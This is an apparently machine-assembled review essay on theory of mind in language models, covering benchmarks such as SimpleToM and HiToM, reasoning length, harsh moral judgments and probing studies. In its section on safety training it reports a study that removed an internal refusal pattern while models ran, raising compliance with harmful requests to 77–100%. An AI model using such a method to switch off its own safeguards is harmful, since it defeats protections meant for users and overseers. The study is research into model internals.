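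DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were mostly in its longest answers. Hard questions could cause both errors and long answers, so Gong and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning directly. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest reduced its HiToM score from 83.8% to 69.3%. Making Qwen3-8B stop and answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. Changing o3's effort made almost no difference on the easier benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms theory of mind on complex tasks, perhaps because a model can't check its intermediate steps as it can in mathematics and so replaces a good first answer with a worse one.

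They limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which may explain part of this result. A token is about four characters of English on average, so a response would reach the limit at roughly 8,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked at between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of these responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. If so, forcing a model to stop sooner would raise its score even if its reasoning was sound. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have left it less room to answer. The limit is less likely to explain the lower scores on ToMATO, where errors were less closely associated with long answers.

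Some of the models' mistakes do seem to be reasoning errors. One model concluded that a character, Owen, believed an object was in its latest location, although he had left before the last move. Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models often checked each of HiToM's fifteen answer options for supporting evidence instead of following the story. Without the options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning off fell. Removing the options may also have shortened the reasoning, so the limit may still explain part of DeepSeek-R1's improvement.

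Ordinary models scored higher with a general chain-of-thought prompt. On HiToM, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. But these starting scores are lower than the same models' scores in the main results, and the improvements are only half as large when measured from the main results.

Gong and colleagues recommend adapting the amount of reasoning to the question, partly because reasoning and ordinary models succeed on different ones. On the 240 hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both with and without reasoning, another 49 only with it, and 39 only without it. Always choosing the better mode for each question would get 146 right, compared with 107 for reasoning alone. This is an upper limit, since some of the difference between the modes is probably luck. A cruder method, which stopped the reasoning once a model had repeatedly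 written "wait", raised one 32-billion-parameter model's HiToM score from 57.1% to 70.1% but made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts Gong and colleagues' findings with the success of thought-tracing, which improved GPT-4o's scores on FANToM by having it track what a character might be thinking. Thought-tracing produces shorter reasoning than leading reasoning models but outperforms them on several benchmarks. This suggests, as do SimpleToM's results, that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the amount. Lupu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), found that reasoning models did worse than older models on theory-of-mind versions of experiments from cognitive science, which is further evidence that reasoning training doesn't automatically improve social understanding.

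### More reliable, or quicker to assume ignorance?

De Haan and colleagues are more positive about reasoning. They gave several models a set of psychological tests and ran Claude with its thinking both on and off. Claude got full marks on the Sally-Anne tests either way, so those tests couldn't show a difference. On a test about who thinks what in a longer story, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. The difference was larger on fourteen questions with small twists meant to mislead a model. Claude earned 10 of 14 points on those with thinking and 7 without.

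In one of these, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys in himself. De Haan and colleagues think cases like this support their view that reasoning mainly adds reliability, which is a version of the unused-knowledge hypothesis.

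The example supports them, but fourteen questions are too few to support a general conclusion. Claude may also have taken the question "why?" as a sign that something was wrong with its answer. And Claude has had reasoning training even when thinking is off, so the comparison doesn't show what that training added. To test this better, De Haan and colleagues suggest collecting many answers from a model before and after reasoning training. If the model sometimes gets a question right before this training, the training has probably made it more reliable without giving it a new ability.

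Thinking didn't help with every twist. In another story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu should be able to see the flower when he comes back into the room, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. Claude reasoned at length and called the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. Or the models may have recognised a familiar kind of story and assumed that Adu must be mistaken.

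In 2025, Kim and colleagues published scores that fit the second explanation, and de Haan and colleagues reanalyse them. The scores come from a reworded version of the ToMi stories, in which some characters have a false belief and others a true one. The table shows percentage accuracy for each type of belief.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
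| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed the same. It answered more often that a character was mistaken, but got no better at telling when that was true. A model with this tendency would gain points on SimpleToM, where every character is unaware of something, and that could explain some of o1-preview's lead there. It can't explain all of it, because o1 shows nearly the same tendency at low effort and did far worse than o1-preview on SimpleToM. More reasoning doesn't always make the problem worse. At high effort, o1 did 12 points better on true beliefs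 than at low effort and lost almost nothing on false ones.

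## Do facts and norms override the character's belief?

Facts and norms often seem to override the character's belief. When a model mispredicts behaviour on SimpleToM, it usually answers from the hidden fact without considering whether the character knows it. But this doesn't fully explain the harsh judgments, because models also condemn characters for actions the models had predicted correctly. In those cases, a model seems to apply a norm, and it is unclear whether that norm comes from safety training.

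### The snake in the toolbox

For example, Emily's neighbour can't see the snake inside her toolbox, so he will probably offer to help her carry it, but GPT-4o wrongly predicted that he would call animal control.

In its written reasoning, the model never explains how the neighbour found out about the snake. It mentions what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, but then continues as if he knew. It rejects the offer of help because he might get bitten, and calls animal control "a more logical and safer response".

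These few lines fit three different explanations:

- **Leaking facts:** the model knows about the snake, and this knowledge gets into its prediction of what the neighbour will do. Psychologists call a similar bias in people the "curse of knowledge".
- **Caution:** safety training has taught the model to favour the responsible option, so it answers what someone *should* do about a snake.
- **Excess rationality:** the model expects people to behave more logically than they really do.

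One story can't show which explanation is right, especially since Gu and colleagues chose it to illustrate the error. GPT-4o gave the same answer without any reasoning, so its written reasoning may only justify an answer it would have given anyway. But the explanations predict different patterns of errors over many stories.

| Explanation | When wrong predictions should be common | What it predicts for judgments |
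|---|---|---|
| Leaking facts | Whenever the model knows something the character doesn't, harmful or not | Harsh, mostly in stories where the model also mispredicts the behaviour |
| Caution | When the hidden fact is dangerous or unethical | Harsh even when the model predicts the behaviour correctly |
| Excess rationality | When people would act irrationally on what they know | Not harsh, because helping a neighbour is rational for someone who doesn't know about the snake |

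### The curse of knowledge

In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed that adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that someone mistaken about its location will look there. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated their experiment with three OpenAI models in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, eds., 2026).

Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Beth moves it to another container and then rearranges all four containers. The model has to give the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container. Alice's false belief is always the same, but the model's knowledge varies. In one condition, the model is told only that the violin is in another container. In the other two, it is told that the violin is in the red container, which now stands where the blue one used to be, or in the purple container, which stands somewhere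 else.

People estimated a 59% to 71% chance that Alice would look in the blue container. When they knew which container held the violin, their estimate for that container rose by 11 points, and by a further 15 points if it was a plausible place for Alice to look.

None of the models showed this bias. GPT-5 was almost perfect in every condition. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if asked where the violin might be. This error is much cruder than the human one, because the model replaces Alice's belief with reality instead of just letting reality bias the estimate. FANToM found a similar error, in which models gave the true fact as the belief of someone who had missed it.

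GPT-4o did better when it knew where the violin was, which is the opposite of a curse of knowledge. When it didn't know, about 70% of its responses were of GPT-4o-mini's kind. When it did know, it usually gave 100% either to the blue container or to whichever one now stood in the blue one's old place. The second answer may be a mistake about how Alice searches, not about what she knows. (If the violin was in the red container, the two mistakes would look the same.)

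GPT-5's result shows that knowing a fact doesn't automatically distort its predictions, yet the model mispredicted behaviour in over a third of SimpleToM's stories. One likely reason for the difference is that the violin story closely resembles the Sally-Anne test and explicitly places Alice outside, while SimpleToM's stories lack these cues. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer, it mentioned research findings on tests like Sally-Anne in about half of its reasoning. The caution explanation also fits GPT-5's success, because a misplaced violin is harmless.

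"Leaking" may also not describe what happens in SimpleToM. If models had trouble setting aside a known fact, we would expect them to make mistakes about the character's awareness too, but most capable models answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Prompts that mention awareness also correct most of their predictions. So these models can set the fact aside when they consider what the character knows, but they often don't consider it. GPT-3.5, by contrast, usually said that the character knew the hidden fact and nearly always predicted what an informed person would do, so it seems to have answered from the facts throughout.

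### Does safety training favour caution?

The wrong option in a SimpleToM behaviour question is often the responsible one, such as reporting the mould or calling animal control. A model will choose it whether it answers from the facts or is biased towards caution. Average scores therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but differences between types of story might.

Behaviour scores vary widely between types of story and are highest for those about health products. In one, a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance but promotes it to an athlete to earn a commission. Models usually predict correctly that the athlete will buy it. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert when a story involves health or drugs.

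That would mean safety training helps, whereas under the caution explanation it does harm. A model that preferred the cautious option would have the athlete avoid the cream. The way the story is written may better explain the high scores. The story states that the therapist knows about the substance and has a motive to hide it, which draws attention to what the athlete doesn't know. The story about Mary's Pringles has no comparable detail.

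Models still do badly when judging the same health stories. They predict that the athlete will buy the cream, then call buying it unreasonable.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B get their least bad judgment scores in stories about what is inside a container. Gu and colleagues think this may be because these stories resemble the Smarties test. Another possible reason is that the contents are often harmless, such as yogurt in a KFC bag or a new toy in a school bag. But a toolbox can hold a venomous snake, so the type of story is a poor measure of harm.

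SimpleToM includes a better measure. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each story from 1 to 5 for how harmful and how unethical it was. They released the ratings with the stories but left it to future research to test whether models do worse on the more harmful ones.

Comparing the three levels of severity would be even cleaner, because the instructions for writing the stories kept the character's actions and the right answer the same at each level. If models did worse as severity rose, that would support the caution explanation. But it wouldn't rule out leaking facts, because fried rats may be harder to ignore than mouldy crisps.

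A test in which the hidden fact is a good one would separate the two explanations better. Suppose Mary picks one of two identical cans, one of which has a prize voucher inside. A model that answers from the facts will predict that she picks the can with the voucher, but a preference for caution gives the model no reason to predict this.

### Switching off refusals

A more direct test is to remove the effects of safety training and see whether predictions improve. Junsol Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, using three small models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and removed it while the model was running. This raised the models' compliance with harmful requests from 2–8% to 77–100%.

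Their accuracy on 400 SimpleToM questions rose by only 0.75 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.752). The p-value implies a margin of error of about five points. These questions covered both awareness and behaviour. If half were about behaviour and the awareness answers didn't change, the true improvement on behaviour could be as much as 11 points, which is far too small to explain a gap like GPT-4o's.

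The same intervention changed other answers a great deal. The models attributed more of a mind to robots, animals and themselves, and became much more likely to say they believed in God. The intervention therefore affected more than refusals, which makes the lack of any clear change on SimpleToM more informative. A follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), also found no significant change on two other theory-of-mind tests.

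Still, removing this pattern isn't the same as undoing safety training. Nearly 90% of the harmful requests that Kim and colleagues used to find the pattern concerned malicious uses, such as cyberattacks. A model could learn to refuse those and separately learn to recommend that people report mouldy food. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4o, and the test left out the judgment questions.

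Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models before and after all of this later training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. They used 120 pairs of models to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The version without the later training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training shifts models' predictions from what people do towards what people endorse.

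This makes the caution explanation more plausible, but it may not apply to Mary. The versions with the extra training did better when people made a single decision, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on lotteries. Buying a can of Pringles is also a single decision. None of these tests involved a harmful fact that the person making the decision didn't know.

### Rational people can be ignorant

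Models predict that people will choose more rationally than they do, at least in games and gambles. GPT-4o did this when it reasoned about the gambles in Liu and colleagues' study. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen. The researchers suggest that models may learn this bias from edited writing, which leaves out many of the mistakes people make.

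Some newer models seem to make the same error. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, researchers had models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. In the usual version, the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same, they would all choose 0, but real players rarely do. The models overestimated how strategically people reason.

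GPT-5 made a similar mistake about the violin. When Yongsatianchot asked how people would answer, it predicted that they would assign the blue container a probability of 80% to 85%, well above what people actually assigned. GPT-5 avoided the curse of knowledge in its own answers but underestimated it in people.

None of this explains why a model would predict that Mary reports the mould. A rational person acts sensibly on the information she has, and Mary has no reason to suspect the chips. A model that treats her as perfectly rational should predict that she pays and classify paying as reasonable. In Liu and colleagues' gambles, everyone could see the odds, so the experiment didn't test whether models treat rational people as informed.

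Excess rationality could explain the error only with an extra assumption. One possible assumption is that a rational person would somehow know about the mould, in which case the model's answer is based on the facts. Another is that a sensible shopper would have checked, which applies a strict norm about how careful people should be.

### Why judgments fall below chance

Leaking facts could produce judgment scores below chance, but they don't seem to fully explain them. A model that judges Mary as though she knew about the mould will call her purchase unreasonable. If leakage were the main cause, we would expect this mistake mainly in stories where the model also predicted that she would report the mould, but models make it in far more stories than that.

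Claude 3 Opus predicted the character's behaviour correctly in 64.4% of stories but judged that behaviour correctly in only 9.6%. So in at least 54.8% of stories, it predicted the action correctly but called it unreasonable. That is at least 85% of the actions it predicted correctly. For GPT-4o, the figure is at least 69%.

GPT-4o still condemned the character in more than half of the stories after a reminder that the character didn't know. If the model were only answering from the facts more often when judging than when predicting, the reminder should have fixed most of its judgments, as it did most of its predictions. A norm explains this better. Some models seem to hold that people shouldn't buy mouldy food or carry a stranger's snake, and don't treat ignorance as a sufficient excuse.

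Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied a norm of this kind to William's colleague in the volleyball story. Its explanation was that even if the colleague didn't know about the spider bite, he should be open to the possibility that William didn't want to play. This is a strict standard, but applying it doesn't involve a mistake about what the colleague knows.

The evidence for a norm is therefore stronger for judgments than for predictions. It doesn't show that safety training is responsible, since a model could also learn from ordinary writing to blame people for bad outcomes. Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with the judgment questions would help test this. If the models became more forgiving without the refusal pattern, safety training would probably be part of the cause.

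## Is the gap an artefact of the questions?

The gap is partly an artefact of the questions. SimpleToM's questions probably make some models look better at explicit theory of mind than they are, and a change of wording or scoring can move a small model's scores by dozens of points. But this doesn't fully explain the gap in larger models. Three of them judged Mary harshly however the researchers phrased the question, and GPT-4 showed a smaller gap on a test that doesn't share SimpleToM's main weakness.

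A gap can be misleading if the explicit score is too high or the applied score is too low. Researchers were already arguing about both kinds of error in 2023, when they were asking whether models had any theory of mind at all.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Early that year, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models stories based on the Smarties and Sally-Anne tests. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag, and 100% to "popcorn" as what she sees when she opens it. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training. Otherwise, he argued, the classic tests don't measure theory of mind, and psychologists would have to rethink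 them.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the same stories and gave them to the same model.

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | She can't tell | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her that it's popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
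| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In Kosinski's other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. When Ullman asked about Mark instead, the model gave a 99% probability that he also thought the cat was in the basket, although he had put it in the box himself.

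Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of his forty tasks and written eight stories about true beliefs. But Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than an average score. He argues that if a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then completely fails on 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply, even though its score is over 99%. He also rejects Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for people and still prove little about a machine that may reach the answer in another way.

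Ullman's argument undermines the claim that GPT-3.5 could reason reliably about beliefs. It doesn't show how often the model failed, and later models did better. GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. By then, Kosinski gave credit for a task only if the model also answered matched true-belief stories correctly, so GPT-4 couldn't have got this score by always naming the place where the object wasn't.

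Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wider set of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. They concluded that shallow shortcuts could explain much of the models' success. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reprints a pair of stories adapted from their work. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. In one version Natalie is out of the room during the move, and in the other she never leaves. ChatGPT answered both times that Natalie would look in box A.

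A model that takes this shortcut gets full marks on false beliefs as long as nobody asks about true ones.

### Right or wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that the two sides of the debate over whether language models have theory of mind were partly answering different questions. Most of the positive evidence shows that models give the same answers as people, whereas most of the negative evidence concerns whether they reach those answers in the same way, so both sides could be right. They favour studying how models reach their answers, because nobody can test every situation in which theory of mind might matter.

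A model can be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because that is where forks usually are. Developers may also train a model on the examples that it failed, which raises its score without necessarily improving its reasoning. (There is little sign of this with SimpleToM. Its stories had been public for ten months when OpenAI released GPT-5, which still got only 40% of the judgments right.)

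A model can also fail for reasons other than a poor understanding of beliefs. To succeed with the transparent bag, it also has to know what transparency implies. People do worse on such altered stories too, though not as badly as models. A written story also differs from a scene acted out with dolls, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. One of Shapira and colleagues' stories introduces a misleading label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which leads readers to expect that someone will be confused. A model that answers that the character was confused is then marked wrong.

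Ullman's own stories have this problem. His version with Mark changes a sentence from the original to "They don't know what happened in the room when they were away", although nothing happened after Mark left. A reader might reasonably suspect that somebody had moved the cat again.

SimpleToM avoids some of these difficulties, since a model that can't follow its short stories should also do badly on the awareness questions. But the assumption of relevance could still widen the gap. The Pringles story opens with the mould, and a reader who assumes the mould matters may expect Mary to do something about it. But the awareness question hints at its own answer, since people seldom ask whether someone is aware of something unless there is some doubt.

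Errors of this kind can still be relevant in practice, though. Matt's assistant has also read about the contaminated burgers, in complaints written because the contamination mattered. If prominent facts distort its predictions in a test, they may also do so when it is helping Matt. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish scientists studying theory of mind, who need a test that isolates it, from developers, who may need to know whether a model can handle all the complications at once.

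### Are the awareness scores too high?

The strongest objection to SimpleToM concerns its answer key. Every main character is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no" and the right answer to the judgment question is always "reasonable". A program that always gave the negative answer, without reading the story, would score 100% on awareness and 0% on judgment. If it guessed on behaviour, its scores would look like this:

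| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative, guesses on behaviour | 100 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 63.2 |

A program with no theory of mind could produce a wider gap than GPT-4o's. The resemblance doesn't prove that GPT-4o works the same way.

Some small models probably do score well on awareness because they tend to answer "no". In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model from the same family with three times as many parameters, scored 62.1%. The smaller model is very unlikely to be that much better at working out what people know. It also scored only 22.1% on behaviour, and its 49.3% on judgment is no better than guessing.

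GPT-oss-20B's scores are even more suspicious. In Saxena and colleagues' study, it scored 100.0% on awareness under every condition, higher than any model in the original paper, and 3.1% on judgment. The negative program would get almost exactly the same scores.

There is also reason to doubt some of the reasoning models' scores. On the reworded ToMi stories, o1 often treated people as mistaken when they weren't. That error would not lower its score on SimpleToM's awareness questions, so its 98.6% there doesn't measure how often it would have recognised that a character did know.

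### Are the applied scores too low?

A preference for negative answers can't directly explain the behaviour scores, because the answer options for those questions are actions. A preference for the letter A doesn't explain the harsh judgments either. Gu and colleagues print one judgment question with "Reasonable" as the first option and another with it as the second. If the order varies like this throughout the test, a model that always chose A would score near 50%, not 15%.

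They also tried other versions of the judgment question on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. In some, they replaced "Not reasonable" with a word such as "Irresponsible" or added a third option. In others, they asked whether Mary's choice was "wrong or reasonable", or whether it was wrong of her to pay for the chips instead of reporting them. None of the three models scored above 30% on any version.

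The last wording is the most informative, although the paper doesn't draw attention to it. The right answer to "Was it wrong of Mary?" is "no", so a model that always said "no" should have done very well. These three models must instead have answered that Mary was wrong, so a simple preference for negative words can't explain their results. A tendency to find fault with people regardless of what they know still could, because the right answer in every version is that Mary did nothing wrong.

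GPT-4o's harshness isn't completely fixed either, since it excused nearly everyone when it had both a reminder and a prompt to think about awareness.

The behaviour questions have a less obvious flaw. The instructions for writing the stories made the wrong option specific to the hidden fact, as in "report the dead cockroach", while the right option stayed "pay for the chips" at every level of severity. A model that matches words will tend to choose the wrong option because that option repeats the most striking words in the story. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-3.5 scored so far below chance.

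Word matching is a poor explanation for the larger models' errors. A mental-state reminder mentions the mould again, which should cause more word-matching errors, but it greatly improved their predictions. Most people given the same stories and options also chose correctly.

### Stories in which Mary knows

The best way to settle this would be to pair each story with one in which the character does know the key fact. For example, the mouldy food could be bread rolls in a clear plastic bag, which Mary turns over to check the price before walking to the cashier. This would reverse the right answers to all three questions, because Mary would probably be aware of the mould and report it, and paying without mentioning it would not be reasonable.

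The table shows what different ways of answering would score on awareness, behaviour and judgment, in that order.

| How the model answers | Mary doesn't know | Mary knows |
|---|---|---|
| Always negative, guesses on behaviour | 100 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 100 |
| From the facts, as if everyone knew them | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Considers what Mary knows only when asked about it | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
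| Always considers what Mary knows | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

SimpleToM has only the middle column, where the negative program looks much like a model that understands Mary's ignorance but doesn't use it. Having both columns makes the two easy to tell apart. It would also make it easy to identify a model that finds fault with everyone, because that model would fault Mary equally often in both versions.

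Gu and colleagues defend using only false beliefs for the same reason psychologists do, which is that if Mary knows about the mould, a model could predict her behaviour from the facts alone. But the added stories would be there to catch models that give the same answer whatever the character knows. A model would get credit only for answering both versions correctly.

BigToM, the test with Noor and the oat milk, scores its questions this way, and GPT-4 still had an 18-point gap between belief and action. A program that always gave the same answer would have scored zero on both. The gap therefore can't come from a one-sided answer key, and GPT-4's explicit score seems genuine. But BigToM is easier than SimpleToM and has no judgment questions, which account for the largest part of SimpleToM's gap in most leading models.

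### One model, two papers

A question's wording and scoring can affect the result as much as the answer key does. Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 failed both of his questions about the transparent bag, but later found that one failure depended on an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the right answer, "popcorn", came out ahead by 58% to 36%.

Qwen-2.5-7B's average on SimpleToM was 28 points higher in Saxena and colleagues' study than in the original paper. The table breaks down its scores and those of Llama-3.1-8B into awareness, behaviour and judgment.

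| Model | Gu and colleagues | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.4 / 25.3 / 23.4 | 83.4 / 50.7 / 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 / 38.5 / 54.6 | 99.4 / 28.9 / 26.2 |

About three-fifths of Qwen's improvement comes from the judgment questions. Qwen condemned most of the characters in one study and excused most of them in the other, and its explicit-to-applied gap fell from 52 points to 21. Llama changed in the opposite direction, and its gap grew from 42 points to 72.

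The two groups also scored answers differently. Gu and colleagues went by the letter a model gave, and Saxena and colleagues by which option it was likelier to write out in full:

score of an option = Σ log P(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Each logarithm is zero or negative, so every extra token can only lower the score. This puts longer options at a disadvantage. "Not reasonable" is longer than "Reasonable", and the wrong action is often longer than the right one, so the method should tend to raise both applied scores.

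That fits Qwen but not Llama, whose applied scores fell, or GPT-oss-20B, with its 3.1%. The effect is also likely to be small, because length would change the answer only when the two options were nearly tied. Suppose a model gives "Not" a probability of 50% and "Reasonable" 40%. The prompt lists the options, so once the model has written "Not", it is almost certain to continue with "reasonable". If that probability is 90%, the full option gets 45%, which is still more than the 40% for "Reasonable".

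The prompt's format may be a bigger problem. The prompt lists the options as A and B and ends with "Answer:", so a model would naturally continue with a letter. The method ignores that letter and compares two continuations that the model may have been unlikely to write. The result could depend on how likely each model is to use words like "no" and "reasonable", which might explain why Qwen and Llama moved in opposite directions.

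It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from scoring, because the prompts were also worded differently. Running the same prompts with both scoring methods would separate the two causes. A change of test method can evidently move a small model's judgment score by 28 to 51 points, so a gap of that size in a single study of a small model is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

### What lies behind a correct answer

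Even with a balanced answer key, a test would check only final answers. *OmniToM* instead has models write out what everyone in a story believes. In its opening example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Since Bob didn't see her move the ball, he should assume that she also thinks it's in the box.

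*OmniToM* uses 895 stories from *ToMBench* (2024), an earlier test on which GPT-4 had outscored people on false-belief questions. *ToMBench* warned against concluding that models have human-level theory of mind, partly because so many false-belief stories follow the same formula. *OmniToM* adds about 25 statements per story, covering the facts and each character's beliefs. Models must first extract these statements, then label each one, for example by whether it is true and who has access to the information.

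The best model reached 85.95% accuracy on labelling but scored only 61.63% on extraction. The extraction score combines the share of a model's statements that match the answer key with the share of the key that the model found. Models scored lower when stating which character believed what than when listing the facts of a story. This supports the suspicion that a model can give a correct final answer without consistently tracking who knows what.

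The extraction score may make models look worse than they are. A story implies far more beliefs than anyone would write down, and a model can lose marks for listing different ones from those in the answer key. Humans annotated only 21 stories. The researchers used those annotations to select Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the key for the other 895. A low score therefore partly reflects disagreement with Claude about which beliefs were worth listing. A model that left out Bob's belief about Alice might also have stated it correctly if asked.

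## What happens inside the model?

When a capable open model answers a question about a character's belief, it looks up the relevant part of the story, and researchers can change its answer by interfering with that lookup. It is unclear whether the model does the same lookup when asked what the character will do. If it often doesn't, that could explain much of the explicit-to-applied gap, but this is still only a hypothesis.

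Researchers need access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5, so the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

### Probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. In every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, and these lists together make up the model's internal activity. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the numbers for the last token determine the next word.

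A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For example, they could record these numbers as the model reads hundreds of stories, label each story by whether the character knows the key fact, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe works on new stories, the numbers contain enough information to predict the label. But the model may not use that information, and may not even have worked out what the character knows. If the stories about uninformed characters all contain the words "does not see", the probe might only be detecting those words.

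An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change part of the model's activity while it runs and check whether the answer changes. They can switch a component off, push the activity in a chosen direction (steering), or replace it with activity from the model's run on another text (swapping). *Use and usability*, a 2026 review of how several fields define representation, also distinguishes information that a system could use from information that affects what it does.

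What a probe can detect inside a model can differ a lot from what the model says. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 98.2% on a measure of how well it ranked hazardous medical cases above harmless ones. The model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a 53-point gap. That isn't quite legitimate, because the figures measure different things, but the model clearly missed many cases that a probe could detect. Sobotka and colleagues call what their probes find in game-playing models "internal beliefs", but stress that the term doesn't imply the models act on them. The same caution applies to the grid-world probes of Okcu and colleagues.

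### Steering towards a false belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They added a statement to each BigToM story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." This is false after the swap, but Noor would believe it if she missed the swap. They trained probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true in reality and whether the character would believe it.

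Many of Mistral's attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false".

The table shows percentage accuracy on false-belief stories, and the share of stories the model got right in both the true-belief and false-belief versions. Steering on the behaviour questions used directions found with belief questions.

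| Model | Belief, false | Belief, both | Behaviour, false | Behaviour, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 31 | 30 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66 | 58 | 40 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47 | 37 | 48 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74 | 38 | 57 | 37 |

Steering in random directions made little difference, so Mistral does seem to use this information. DeepSeek's result is less impressive because steering mostly made it more likely to say that the character was mistaken. It got many more false beliefs right but did worse on true ones, and the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed.

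The belief directions also improved predictions of behaviour about as much as directions found with behaviour questions did. This suggests that both kinds of question draw on some of the same information. But neither model had an explicit-to-applied gap on false beliefs to begin with, so the experiment can't show why a model would get the belief right and the behaviour wrong.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar attention heads in models that also process images or video. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, information about characters' beliefs is more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But it is still sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt, while information about reality is fairly stable.

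### How a model looks up a belief

Zhu and colleagues showed that the information exists, but not how a model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process step by step, mainly in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

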